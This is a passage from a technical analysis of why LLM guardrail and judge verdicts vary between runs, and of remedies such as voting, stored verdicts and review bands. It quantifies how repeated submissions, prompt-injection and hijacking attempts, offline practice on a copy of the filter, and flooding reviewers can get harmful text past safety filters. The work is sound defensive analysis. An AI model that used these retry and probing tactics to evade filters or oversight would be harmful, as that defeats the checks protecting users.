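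A guardrail service often runs as several processes, or running copies of the program, and each can have its own category order. Suppose four processes share requests equally, and only one has an order that leads the model to block a certain borderline text. Each process always gives the same verdict on that text, but across the service the block probability is 0.25 and the flip rate is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%. Restarting the service produces four new orders, which may change the text's block probability considerably.

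A developer who calls the guardrail 20 times from one running program will see none of this, because the order stays fixed until the program restarts. *nondet*, a testing tool on PyPI (Python's public package library), therefore runs each function in fresh processes. Even that can miss the problem, because three items have only six possible orders. If all six are equally likely, three fresh processes will share the same order 2.8% of the time (1/6 × 1/6).

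Python dictionaries, which pair keys with values, have kept their items in insertion order since Python 3.7, so the tool's documentation is out of date when it says that their order varies in the same way. However, if code fills a dictionary by looping over a set, the items will be in the set's random order.

In Go, another common language for server software, the order can change within a single process. Go's specification does not guarantee that two loops over the same map, its equivalent of a dictionary, visit the items in the same order. The variation is deliberate, and *runtime* (Symonds, 2014), a change to Go's source code, added a test that checks the order is random.

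The fix in both languages is to sort the categories before building the prompt, or to keep them in an ordered list. Operators using Python can also keep the hashes constant with the PYTHONHASHSEED setting, but sorting avoids two problems that this setting does not. According to LWN, the programmer Steven D'Aprano warned that a set's order also depends on the sequence in which the program added and removed items, and that a new version of Python could change the order.

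### How much order affects verdicts

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested four models with the same safety rules in their original order, reversed and shuffled. The models ran at temperature 0 and processed one text at a time.

| Model | Texts whose verdict changed | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-3B | 34.3% | 60.7% | 67.1% |
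| Qwen3-4B | 20.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 13.3% | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 10.9% | 77.3% | 77.7% |

The first column appears to be an any-change rate. With three orders and two possible verdicts, the flip rate between two orders would be two-thirds as high, or about 7 to 23%. DynaGuard-8B lost the most accuracy, although its developers trained it specifically to apply rules the operator supplies.

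The experiment did not include unchanged repeats, so it has no noise floor. But noise probably explains very little for Qwen3-4B. In a separate test on 100 texts from the same dataset, its accuracy was identical in all 15 runs, even with random sampling on.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured a noise floor, which is how often verdicts changed when the same input was repeated. Their LLM judges read records of what AI agents had done and decided whether the agents had followed a safety policy. In one test, the researchers moved the policy's exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the start, and three human annotators confirmed that the meaning had not changed. After subtracting the noise floor, the move changed 6.4% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. The larger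 GPT-5.6 Sol showed no increase over the noise floor.

The order of the material being judged can also change the verdict. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, judges picked the better of two answers. Reversing the order of the answers changed 3.7% of Jev's verdicts on one test set and 11.1% on a harder one, compared with 1.5% and 0.9% for GPT-6 Astra. In another test, with four answers per prompt, Jev picked the same answer in all four orders for 87 of 100 prompts. When the team repeated the original order four days later, 99 verdicts stayed the same, so most of the changes came from the order.

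Jev's changes were concentrated among close calls, as the threshold model predicts. Reversing the answers changed 46% of verdicts when Jev's confidence was below 0.6, but only 3 of 1,293 when it was 0.9 or higher. GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern, but some other judges did not. For Qwen3.5, 70% of the changes occurred at a confidence of 0.9 or higher, so an operator can't assume that a confident verdict would stay the same if the order changed.

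Order affects a language model because the model normally encodes the position of every token, so the same rule produces different internal numbers at the top and bottom of a list. *SafeWatch* (2024) describes a video guardrail that avoids this by encoding each rule without reference to its place in the list, and shuffling the rules did not affect its output.

All these experimenters changed the order on purpose. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often random set order changes a working guardrail's verdicts. The effect could be smaller than in the rule-shuffling test if the prompt lists short category names instead of full rules.

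### How many rules the judge sees at once

The surrounding code also affects how many rules are in each call. It might split a long policy across several calls, or a server might fail to load part of the policy. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the number of rules in a call can change the verdict, even when the wording of each rule stays the same.

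Six judges assessed 500 conversations between users and AI models against 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each judge saw all the rules together and, in separate calls, one rule at a time. The experimenters counted a conversation as inconsistent if the verdict on the whole set didn't match the separate verdicts, for example if the judge found no violation overall but found one when it saw a rule alone. The inconsistency rate was roughly 10 to 30% with two rules and 40 to 80% with all 57.

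Part of this rise could come from making more separate calls, since each one is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly found a violation in 1% of single-rule calls, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 57 calls would be 1 − 0.99^57, or about 44%.

Comparing individual rules avoids this problem. The rate at which a judge found violations changed significantly for 65 to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and the judges were almost always more lenient when given a rule along with the others. They ran at temperature 1, but random sampling would not push verdicts so consistently in one direction.

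In an example from Liao and colleagues, an AI model told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57 rules. If other judges behave similarly, a server that loads only part of its policy could block texts that a server with the full policy allows.

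### Parallel checks and tied examples

Some guardrails run several checks at once to save time. If the code acts on whichever result arrives first, the verdict can depend on network delays and server load, which programmers call a race condition. Suppose a classifier always allows a certain text and an LLM judge always blocks it. If the classifier finishes first in 80% of runs, the block probability is 0.2 and the flip rate is 32%.

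The code can avoid the race by combining the results under a fixed rule, such as blocking if any check blocks. Under that rule, it can block as soon as one check does, because later results can't change the verdict, but it must wait for every check before allowing a text. The reported reason for a block may still vary if two checks block the same text for different reasons.

Other guardrails search a database for similar past cases and add them to the prompt as examples. Suppose a guardrail retrieves the three closest cases, and the top four similarity scores are 0.91, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.85. The search may return either of the last two. If the guardrail blocked one of those cases and allowed the other, the choice between them could change the model's verdict. Sorting tied cases by a fixed identifier solves this, but it doesn't help with near-ties, which can swap places if rounding errors change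 the scores.

### Unreadable answers and timeouts

If the model's answer is unreadable or arrives too late, the guardrail applies its default action. Let p be the chance of this on any one run. If the guardrail fails closed (blocks by default), a harmless text that the model would always allow is blocked with probability p. If it fails open (allows by default), a harmful text that the model would always block gets through with probability p. In both cases the flip rate is 2p(1−p). If the model's usual verdict matches the default, the failure doesn't change the guardrail's verdict.

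For some models, p is large enough to matter. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Qwen3.6 27B failed to return a valid output for 174 of 5,172 judgments (3.4%), partly because its provider limited the rate of requests. Jev returned a valid output every time. If every text had a 3.4% chance of failure, the flip rate would be about 6.5% for texts whose usual verdict differs from the default. This is similar to the flip rates of LLM judges in the moderation test described earlier.

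Weng and colleagues had more trouble getting readable answers from Gemini 3 Flash. They asked for JSON but did not use the providers' tools for enforcing the format. Even with up to two retries, only 245 of 300 cases were usable. In those cases, the model's answers to reworded policies were unreadable in 153 of 735 comparisons. The rate of changed verdicts was 7.6 percentage points above the noise floor when they left these comparisons out, and 26.6 points above it when they counted them all as changes. A stability test that discards unreadable answers can therefore make a guardrail look much steadier than it is for users.

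Recording why a guardrail blocked a text lets operators separate formatting problems from texts that the model judged harmful. For example, the any-guardrail library's code for *WildGuard* blocks a text when it can't find a verdict, and it adds a parse-failure flag to the result.

Timeouts, which limit how long the code waits for an answer, have the same effect. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6 Astra's median response time was 1.89 seconds, but 5% of calls took longer than 3.86 seconds. With a 3.86-second limit, a guardrail would return its default verdict in 5% of runs, which gives a flip rate of 9.5% for texts that usually get a different verdict. Jev answered 95% of calls within 0.24 seconds, so the same limit would rarely affect it. These figures come from only 120 calls per system, so the slowest 5% is about six calls.

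The chance of a timeout also depends on server load and text length. A guardrail that fails open could therefore be least reliable when the service is busiest. If timeouts were independent, retrying once would cut a 5% failure rate to 0.25%, but during an overload the retry is also likely to be slow.

### Hidden context and version changes

Code may add details to the prompt that are irrelevant to the decision. Weng and colleagues added version tags, timestamps and reviewer IDs to their policy, and 2.5 to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. These rates include ordinary noise. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, but its flip rate was 6.8% even when nothing changed.

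Two products may also add different context to the same message. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why the same input passes Guardrails in Agent Builder*, a user describes a message that passed every guardrail check in Agent Builder, OpenAI's tool for designing AI agents, but failed in ChatKit, its toolkit for adding a chat window to an app. The user says the settings and workflow were the same, and asks whether ChatKit adds instructions before the check. This is unconfirmed, and the post doesn't give the number of attempts in each product, so a random flip could also explain the difference. Comparing the complete inputs to the two guardrails would show whether the context differed.

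The model can also change. Many operators call a hosted model by an alias, a general name that the vendor can redirect to a newer version. If the vendor introduces that version gradually, some servers will run the old version while others run the new one, and verdicts on the same text could alternate within minutes.

Jev changed 7 of 350 decisions between rounds of data collection but none in 96 direct repeats. A new version may explain the difference, but so may chance. Operators can reduce this uncertainty by requesting a fixed version where the vendor offers one and by storing the version name returned with each verdict.

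## What repeated attempts do to an unstable filter

When a verdict can vary, resending a blocked text gives it another chance to pass. Let p be the chance that a guardrail lets a particular text through on one attempt. For a guardrail that only blocks or allows, p = 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the guardrail blocks all k of them is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one pass = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

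At p = 5%, this is 64% for 20 attempts and 95% for 60.

How much retries help depends on the cause of the instability. A text has an even chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts if its chance on each attempt, p, is about 3.4%. In the earlier example of small numerical noise, with a threshold of 0.5 and a σ of 0.01, a text with that p has an underlying score of about 0.518, so 20 attempts have roughly the effect of raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.52. If the guard instead samples its label at temperature 1, a text with the same p has a score of about 0.966, so 20 attempts give an even chance to a text that the guard scored as almost certainly harmful.

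### Why the average miss rate is not enough

An average miss rate of 5% can lead to very different results after retries. This table shows the share of harmful inputs that pass at least once:

| How the misses are spread | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input passes 5% of the time | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% of inputs pass half the time, the rest never | 5% | 10% | 10% |
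| 5% of inputs always pass, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With a 5% average, exposure is highest when every input has the same 5% chance of passing, and lowest when the same 5% of inputs pass every time and the rest never do. An operator can't tell from the average alone where in this range a filter falls.

Two Anthropic tests of Claude Opus 5 show how much this matters. They measured whether instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads could take control of the agent. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario. With reasoning on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding scenarios and 0.54% in scenarios where the agent operated a computer. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, and the computer-use successes all came from 1 of 14. If every computer-use scenario had the same 0.54% success rate, the formula would predict at least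 one success in about nine of the 14.

Other tests also found that repeated attempts raised the success rate less than the single-attempt average would suggest. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five attacks on an agent running an older Claude model. Their average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25, whereas a uniform 57% chance per attempt would have produced almost 100%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in tests by the security firm Gray Swan had success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. A uniform 4.7% chance per attempt would give 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

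These tests measured attacks on agents, and the attempts were not necessarily identical. *The Instability of Safety* repeated identical requests, but sent them to chat models without a separate filter. In 454 of 3,504 combinations of a model and a harmful request (13%), the model fully complied at least once in 20 runs. For the median combination in this group, the expected number of attempts needed for full compliance was two, or a p of 50%. These figures are close to the example in which 10% of inputs pass half the time. However, the group includes requests that a model always answered, and 20 runs would miss many requests with a small p.

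So a developer has to run each input many times to estimate exposure. Estimating p for each input and putting it into the formula fails for inputs that never passed during testing, because it treats them as perfectly safe. An input with a p of 0.3% has a 74% chance of never passing in 100 test runs, but a 95% chance of passing at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, address this by fitting a curve, called a Beta distribution, to the spread of p over all the inputs. They show that the share of inputs that have never passed shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) as the number of attempts, N, grows. The exponent α comes from the fitted curve. After measuring the success rate over n attempts, a developer can estimate it for a larger number:

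success over N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success over n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 40% of inputs passed at least once in 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 70% would pass at least once in 1,000.

The team tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two chat models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate over 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. More attempts could also reverse the ranking of attack methods. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but more often when both had 15. Because the attack methods could change the wording on each attempt, these results don't show how quickly exact repeats would succeed. A fitted α also applies only to the system and the kind of inputs it was fitted on.

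### When attempts are not independent

The estimate from Feng and colleagues assumes that each input has a fixed p and that the attempts on it are independent. These assumptions are reasonable for random sampling without a fixed seed, but less so for batching noise, which varies with server load, or for the order of a set, which can stay the same until the program restarts.

Suppose the server is busy 10% of the time, and a text passes half the time when the server is busy but never otherwise. The average p is 5%. Twenty attempts within a minute will probably all meet the same conditions, so the chance of at least one pass is only about 10%. Twenty attempts at random times over several weeks would have a 64% chance of at least one pass. This is the same calculation as for two groups of inputs, with busy and quiet periods as the groups.

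How a service distributes requests can matter just as much. Suppose only one of its four processes has a category order that lets a certain text through. If the service sends each request to a random process, a user who submits the text 20 times has a 99.7% chance of getting it through at least once. If it keeps each user on one process, the chance stays at 25% however often the user tries, at least until a restart.

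A quick repeat test can therefore underestimate what a patient attacker could achieve, as with the flip rate. None of the experiments described here measured how strongly attempts on a deployed guardrail depend on one another.

### Later checks and false blocks

To cause harm, an attacker has to get past all the checks on the same attempt, because the main model may refuse a request that the input filter passes, and an output guard may block the reply. If the input filter passes a text 5% of the time, the model then complies 10% of the time and the output guard misses the reply 20% of the time, the chance of success is 0.1% per attempt and about 2% over 20 attempts. This estimate assumes that the checks fail independently, and it will be too low if the same text tends to get past all of them.

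Anthropic's tests suggest that layered safeguards can work well together. The tests covered 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. One safeguard inspected what the agent read, and another blocked dangerous tool calls. With reasoning on, at least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 81 scenarios without these safeguards and in 1 with them. For Opus 5, the number fell from 11 to 0.

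Added checks did less in the computer-use test. For Opus 4.8 with reasoning on, they reduced the share of successful attempts from 7.1% to 5.1%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 7 to 8 out of 14. The one-scenario increase is probably chance, but a safeguard can stop some attempts without protecting more scenarios from an attacker who keeps trying.

Retries also help users whose requests the guardrail wrongly blocks. If it blocks a harmless text half the time, the chance that it blocks both the first attempt and a retry is 25%. But retries do little when the false blocks are stable. In the whole moderation test by Li and colleagues, only 4 of Jev's actions changed, so at least 50 of the 54 repeats of harmless requests it had flagged got the same action as before. Users who keep getting wrongly blocked would need a way to appeal.

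GPT-6 Astra's actions changed more often, but the published totals don't show how many of its 15 false flags a retry would have reversed. Retries also favor persistent users, because someone with a legitimate question may give up after two blocks while an attacker's program can keep going.

### Randomness as a defense

Randomness stops an attacker from predicting a filter's verdict, but the attacker can still repeat the query. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) argue in *ADS-C* that repetition defeats any defense that draws new random noise on every query. Their system protects a classifier from people who try to copy it by collecting its output probabilities. It distorts those probabilities without changing the most likely label.

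If the distortion were random on each query, someone could send the same input many times and average the replies to remove most of it. Averaging 100 independent replies would reduce it to a tenth of its size. The system therefore calculates the distortion from the input itself. An optional version adds a random choice, but makes it only once per input, using a fixed seed. In both versions, repeating the query returns the same reply, so averaging doesn't help.

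This argument applies even more strongly to a safety filter, because an attacker may only need to get past it once and doesn't need to average anything.

But a deterministic filter makes the same mistakes every time. Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge this drawback in a version of their system that deliberately changes some labels. They consider fixed errors arguably better than varying answers, and note that finding the errors would require access to the original classifier. Attackers of a safety filter often don't need that access, because they can tell from the reply that a text has passed. They can then reuse the text or share it.

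Whether noise helps the attacker depends on how many passes they need. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes requests that succeed at least once in k attempts from those that succeed every time. If a text's p is 50%, at least one pass in 20 attempts is almost certain, but the chance that all 20 pass is about one in a million. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer needs only one pass, so noise helps them. Someone sending the same scam to thousands of people needs many passes, and a noisy filter would stop about half of the messages, while a deterministic filter that misses the scam would let them all through.

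Making the random choice once per input prevents exact repeats from getting a new verdict. However, an added space could still trigger a new choice unless the filter first removes such differences. A stable verdict on one wording also does not protect against other wordings. Li and colleagues ran an automated search that kept altering harmful requests. Of the 50 requests they started from, the search got 5 past Jev and 11 past GPT-6 Astra, but chance could explain that difference.

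### Responses to repeated submissions

An operator can store each block and apply it whenever the same text returns. Resubmitting a blocked text unchanged then no longer helps, but false blocks also persist. If all users share the stored blocks and the guardrail has a 5% chance of blocking a particular harmless message each time it is checked, there is a 64% chance that the message will be blocked for everyone after 20 submissions. Storing blocks separately for each user or letting them expire would limit the effect of a false block.

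Exact matching misses edited texts, so operators may also need to count near-identical submissions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching (comparing short codes computed from content) and blocklists among the company's detection tools. OpenAI's trained staff review flagged accounts and conversations in context.

Limits on attempts work best when p is small. When p is 1%, a limit of five attempts keeps the chance that any of them passes just below 5%. When p is 5%, a single attempt reaches that level.

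Suspending users who keep trying is another option. Let d be the chance that a block leads to a suspension. Each attempt then ends in a pass, with probability p, in a suspension, with probability (1 − p)d, or in a block after which the attacker can try again. If the attacker never gives up,

chance of a pass before suspension = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p = 5% and d = 10%, this is about 34%. If the attacker can open five accounts, it rises to 88%, so suspensions are much less effective when new accounts are easy to get.

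Suspensions can also affect legitimate users. If each of a user's harmless requests had a 10% chance of being blocked, the user would have a 32% chance of at least three blocks in 20 requests. Counting repeated submissions of similar content would distinguish this user from an attacker better than counting all blocks.

Operators can also set an alert for any text that passes after being blocked earlier. The filter's instability alone will cause many of these alerts. Half of all flips go from block to allow, so at a flip rate of 2%, about 1% of texts sent twice would trigger an alert. The alert may also come too late, because the user could already have the answer.

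OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes several of these responses. The company can delay its reply to a suspicious user while it runs more checks, and can block that user from its models after a high-confidence violation. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organization's access to GPT-5. A program can make 20 attempts in minutes, so the errors and the blocks on individual users do more to limit retries than the seven-day deadline.

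Blocking individuals depends on OpenAI's business customers attaching a stable identifier to each of their users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends this so that the company can trace activity to one person. OpenAI also tells customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

OpenAI may temporarily suspend access to its cybersecurity models once suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that this may occasionally affect legitimate security research, but users can appeal. If a customer doesn't identify its users separately, the whole organization may lose access.

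OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of attempts users make before these measures stop them, or the share of suspensions that are mistaken. Anthropic argues that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection, and therefore describes its tests with many attempts as deliberately permissive. The tests don't measure detection, so they can't show how much difference it makes.

Monitoring is also less useful if the attacker can buy access to the same filter and practice elsewhere. Li and colleagues consider this realistic for Jev, which costs $0.042 per million input tokens and returned a verdict in a median of 0.7 seconds in their tests. The attacker could find a text that passes reliably and then send it to the target service once, so the operator would have no earlier blocks or repeated submissions to detect.

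## Ways to make verdicts repeatable, and what they cost

Sorting the inputs, lowering the temperature and using batch-invariant kernels each remove one cause of unstable verdicts. Customers of a hosted guardrail often can't lower the temperature or change the kernels, but they can choose how to turn the guardrail's answers into a final decision.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves | Main cost |
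|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Rare, isolated failures | Close calls and consistent errors | Two or more calls per text |
| Block if any run blocks | Passes of harmful texts | Consistent misses | More false blocks |
| Stored verdicts | Flips on exact repeats | Edited texts and wrong first verdicts | Upkeep of the store |
| Review band | Direct changes between allow and block | Changes at the edges of the band | Reviewers' time or a second model |
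| Fixed rules | Flips on texts that match a rule | Flips on all other texts | Writing rules, and false blocks that never vary |

### Majority voting

Suppose an operator runs a guardrail three times on each text and follows the majority. The vote blocks the text if two or three runs block it, so

block probability of the vote = q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

If a single run blocks a text with probability q = 0.8, a majority vote of three runs blocks it 89.6% of the time, and a vote of five blocks it 94.2% of the time. The flip rate falls from 32% for a single run to 19% with three runs and 11% with five. Voting does not help when q = 0.5, because a majority vote over any odd number of runs still blocks the text half the time.

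Taking a majority vote over several runs makes a text's more common verdict more likely, even if that verdict is wrong. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) analyses this effect for yes-or-no decisions. If a guardrail blocks a harmful text in only 40% of runs, a majority vote over three runs blocks it 35% of the time, and a vote over five runs blocks it 32% of the time.

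Most flips occur on close calls, where voting helps least. In the score-plus-noise model, a majority vote over three calls gives the same verdict as comparing the median of the three scores with the threshold. The median varies about two-thirds as much as a single score, so voting cuts the overall flip rate by only about a third. For a guardrail that samples its label, a similar calculation gives a 37% reduction. If the guardrail returns a score, averaging three scores cuts the flip rate by about 42% for the same number of calls.

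Voting works much better on rare failures that could affect any text. If 3.4% of answers are unreadable, as with Qwen3.6, a vote of three gives the default verdict about 0.3% of the time. For texts that usually get a verdict other than the default, the flip rate falls from 6.5% to 0.7%. Retrying only the unreadable answers would take fewer model calls than voting.

The flip rate also limits how much voting can improve accuracy. If a single run on a text is right with probability s, a vote of three changes the chance of a right verdict by s(1 − s)(2s − 1). This is at most s(1 − s), which is half the text's flip rate, so a vote of three can raise overall accuracy by at most half the overall flip rate. Jev's flip rate on moderation was 1%, so a vote of three could raise its accuracy by at most half a percentage point, even though Jev missed 21% of the harmful requests and flagged 27% of the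 harmless ones.

Liu's test for whether voting will help needs only two runs on a set of labeled texts. A vote of three is sure to improve accuracy if pairs of verdicts with exactly one right are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong, or equivalently, if the flip rate exceeds the error rate of a single run. GPT-6 Astra fails the test on moderation, with a flip rate of 7.5% and an error rate of 18%. With these figures, Liu's formulas put the effect of a vote of three between a loss of 2.2 points and a gain of 3.4. The true range is probably narrower, because some of the flips were between review and block, which both count as catching the text.

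Experiments on other tasks found small gains from voting or none. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, voting over three calls on legal documents cost three times as much as one call, and the results did not establish that it was more accurate. Voting could not change the verdicts of one model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, because it gave the same answer all 12 times on each of the 30 items. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two transcripts meant the same thing. Three rounds of voting raised the correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, but five rounds did worse than three overall.

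The number of votes needed depends on how close the cases are. Yagubyan's judges, which compared closely matched answers, needed 11 votes on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 runs. The least stable questions needed 15. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 records of AI agents' work, eight times each, for whether the agents misreported how many files they had read. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the records. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, so making eight calls instead of one would have changed only about 2% of the verdicts.

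A vote of three doesn't always need three calls, since the third can't change the result when the first two agree. At a flip rate of 7.5%, the average is 2.075 calls per text. But a text takes longer when the first two answers differ, because the software waits for both before making the third call.

### Votes that are not independent

The voting formula is valid only if the runs are independent. If three requests use the same seed, or a cache answers the last two, the operator is counting one vote three times. If a process has an unlucky category order, that order will also affect all three requests sent to it. To get independent votes, the operator should vary the seed, bypass the cache and, if possible, spread the requests over several processes.

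Another option is to poll different models and take the majority verdict. Weng and colleagues prove that if three judges' verdicts flip independently, with average probability u, the majority verdict flips with probability at most 3u². At u = 5%, that is 0.75%. Their proof covers flips caused by rewording the policy without changing its meaning, in clear-cut cases, but the same argument applies to random flips.

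Different models can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested how well nine judges from seven model families could tell whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors were so similar that the panel was worth only about 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best member. A mixed panel may therefore make verdicts steadier without making them much more accurate.

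### Blocking if any run blocks

A stricter rule is to allow a text only if every run allows it. For a harmful text with q = 0.8, three runs cut the chance of passing from 20% to 0.8%. This also protects against retries. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one pass falls from 99% to 15%, while a majority vote of three would lower it only to 89%.

The rule also blocks harmless texts more often. If a guardrail blocks a harmless text in 10% of runs, the rule raises that false-block rate to 27%, while a majority vote would cut it to 2.8%. The rule makes the verdict on that text less stable too, raising its flip rate from 18% to 40%.

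Blocking an input if any run flags it has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. An operator who can see the scores could lower the threshold instead and avoid the extra calls. The rule makes most sense when the guardrail returns only a label and a missed attack would do far more damage than a false block.

### Stored verdicts

An operator can store every verdict, not just blocks, so that an exact repeat always gets the same verdict. The software looks up each stored verdict by a key, usually a hash, computed from everything that affects the decision.

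The key for a stored verdict needs more than the user's text. *Guarded Commits* (2026), which describes a system for reusing approvals of AI-generated work, argues that reuse is safe only if the key contains every input relevant to the decision or a separate check covers whatever is missing. Its keys include the policy version. A guardrail's key should also include the surrounding conversation, the prompt template, the thresholds and a fixed model version. If the key used a model alias instead, the vendor could point the alias to a new model while the store kept returning the old model's verdicts.

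Sometimes the context is too complex to put in a cache key. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that controls what coding agents can access. A language model decides on requests that the preset rules don't cover, and the system reuses those decisions only within a single run on one task, because another task might need a different level of trust.

Changing one character of a text changes its key, so looking up the edited text won't find the verdict stored for the original. Removing extra spaces before computing the key solves only the simplest cases. If no request matches an earlier one, the store saves no work.

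*Case as Judge* (2026) presents a system that searches for similar past cases instead of exact matches. It describes each text by features such as topic and main claim, finds stored cases with similar descriptions, and labels the text by a vote among those that are similar enough. This can catch reworded texts, but each stored case has its own similarity threshold, and the verdict on a text near a threshold could still flip. If a model writes the descriptions, they may also vary between runs.

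Storing verdicts also preserves mistakes. If a guardrail blocks a harmful text in 80% of runs, the first verdict has a 20% chance of allowing it. The guardrail will then allow that text for everyone who sends it until the entry expires or someone corrects it. Storage reduces the flip rate to zero but leaves the average chance of a wrong verdict at 20%. Storing the majority verdict from five runs cuts that chance to 5.8%, and the operator pays for the extra calls only once per text.

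Operators need a way to find and correct wrong entries. *Guarded Commits* requires every reused decision to point to an original decision, made by a person or an approved automatic process, and never to another copy. An auditor who finds a bad verdict can therefore trace it to that original.

### Review bands

An operator can send inputs that score near the threshold to a person or a second model instead of allowing or blocking them outright. The verdict then changes directly from allow to block only if noise moves the score across the whole review range.

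The earlier example, with a threshold of 0.5, a σ of 0.01 and a density of 1, shows what a wider band buys:

| Review band | Texts sent to review | Flips directly between allow and block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.13% |
| 0.495–0.505 | 1% | 0.40% |
| 0.49–0.51 | 2% | 0.10% |
| 0.48–0.52 | 4% | 0.002% |

A service with a million requests a day would need 40,000 reviews a day for the widest band. If the noise were ten times larger, the band would have to be ten times wider to give the same protection, and it would cover 40% of texts at the same density.

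The widest band nearly eliminates direct flips, but it has two edges where verdicts can switch between automatic and reviewed. If those changes count as flips, the overall flip rate rises from 1.1% to about 2.3%. These changes affect the outcome only when the reviewer disagrees with the automatic verdict, but they can delay a user's answer.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* tested a similar arrangement for choosing the better of two answers. Jev's verdict stood if its confidence was at least 0.9, and GPT-6 Astra decided the rest. The results depended heavily on the workload:

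| Test set | Sent to GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy, combined | Accuracy, GPT-6 Astra alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (harder) | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |

The band also covered most of the unstable verdicts, because reversing the answers rarely changed Jev's choice when it was confident.

Operators therefore have to choose the band using their own traffic. The study recommends running both models on about 100 labeled examples and estimating how much accuracy each cut-off would lose. Choosing a cut-off with an average loss within two points left a risk of about 45% that the true loss exceeded two points. Requiring the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss to stay within two points reduced that risk to about 5%.

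A second model can add instability. GPT-6 Astra changed its moderation verdicts 7.5 times as often as Jev. If Jev sent 10% of texts to GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra flipped on 15% of them, those flips would affect 1.5% of all texts, more than Jev's overall flip rate of 1%. Human reviewers vary too. Yagubyan cites earlier work in which people evaluating generated text disagreed in about 20% of pairs. Storing the reviewer's decision would at least keep the verdict from changing when the same text arrives again.

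*AdaGuard* (2026) makes the second look part of the guard model itself. For each policy, the model predicts whether the case is hard. To save time, it gives a verdict immediately on easy cases and reasons first only on hard ones. However, if the predicted difficulty changes between runs, the model will reason before its verdict in one run and not in another.

Attackers can also try to overload the reviewers by getting harmless requests flagged. Li and colleagues tested harmless requests with an added sentence saying that the wording might sound alarming but was legitimate. The three GLM judges flagged 19 to 31% of the requests with that sentence, up from 9 to 12% without it. The sentence had no clear effect on Jev or the GPT judges.

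### Fixed rules for clear cases

Ordinary code can decide some cases without a model, and it gives the same answer every time. In *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a guide from the workflow software company Temporal, a language model labels each message as safe, for review or to be blocked. Code then searches for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words, and changes the verdict to block if it finds any. In the guide's example, the model rates an advertisement as safe, but the code blocks it because it contains an email address. The record keeps the model's reasoning so that an auditor can see both decisions.

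These rules can only make a verdict stricter, so they don't stop the model from sometimes blocking a harmless text. Temporal suggests lists of allowed content as a possible extension. Fixed rules also repeat the same mistakes, since a rule that bans a word will block a news report or a request for help that contains it as reliably as an abusive message.

Applying the rules before the model also saves model calls. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* used a program to check each record for whether the agent had opened every required file, and sent the model only the 774 records in which the agent had not.

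Fixed rules probably remove fewer flips than you would expect from the share of traffic they handle, because clear cases tend to score far from the threshold and rarely flip anyway. They are more useful when a timeout or a manipulated model would otherwise let a clear violation through.

### Using disagreement to repair the policy

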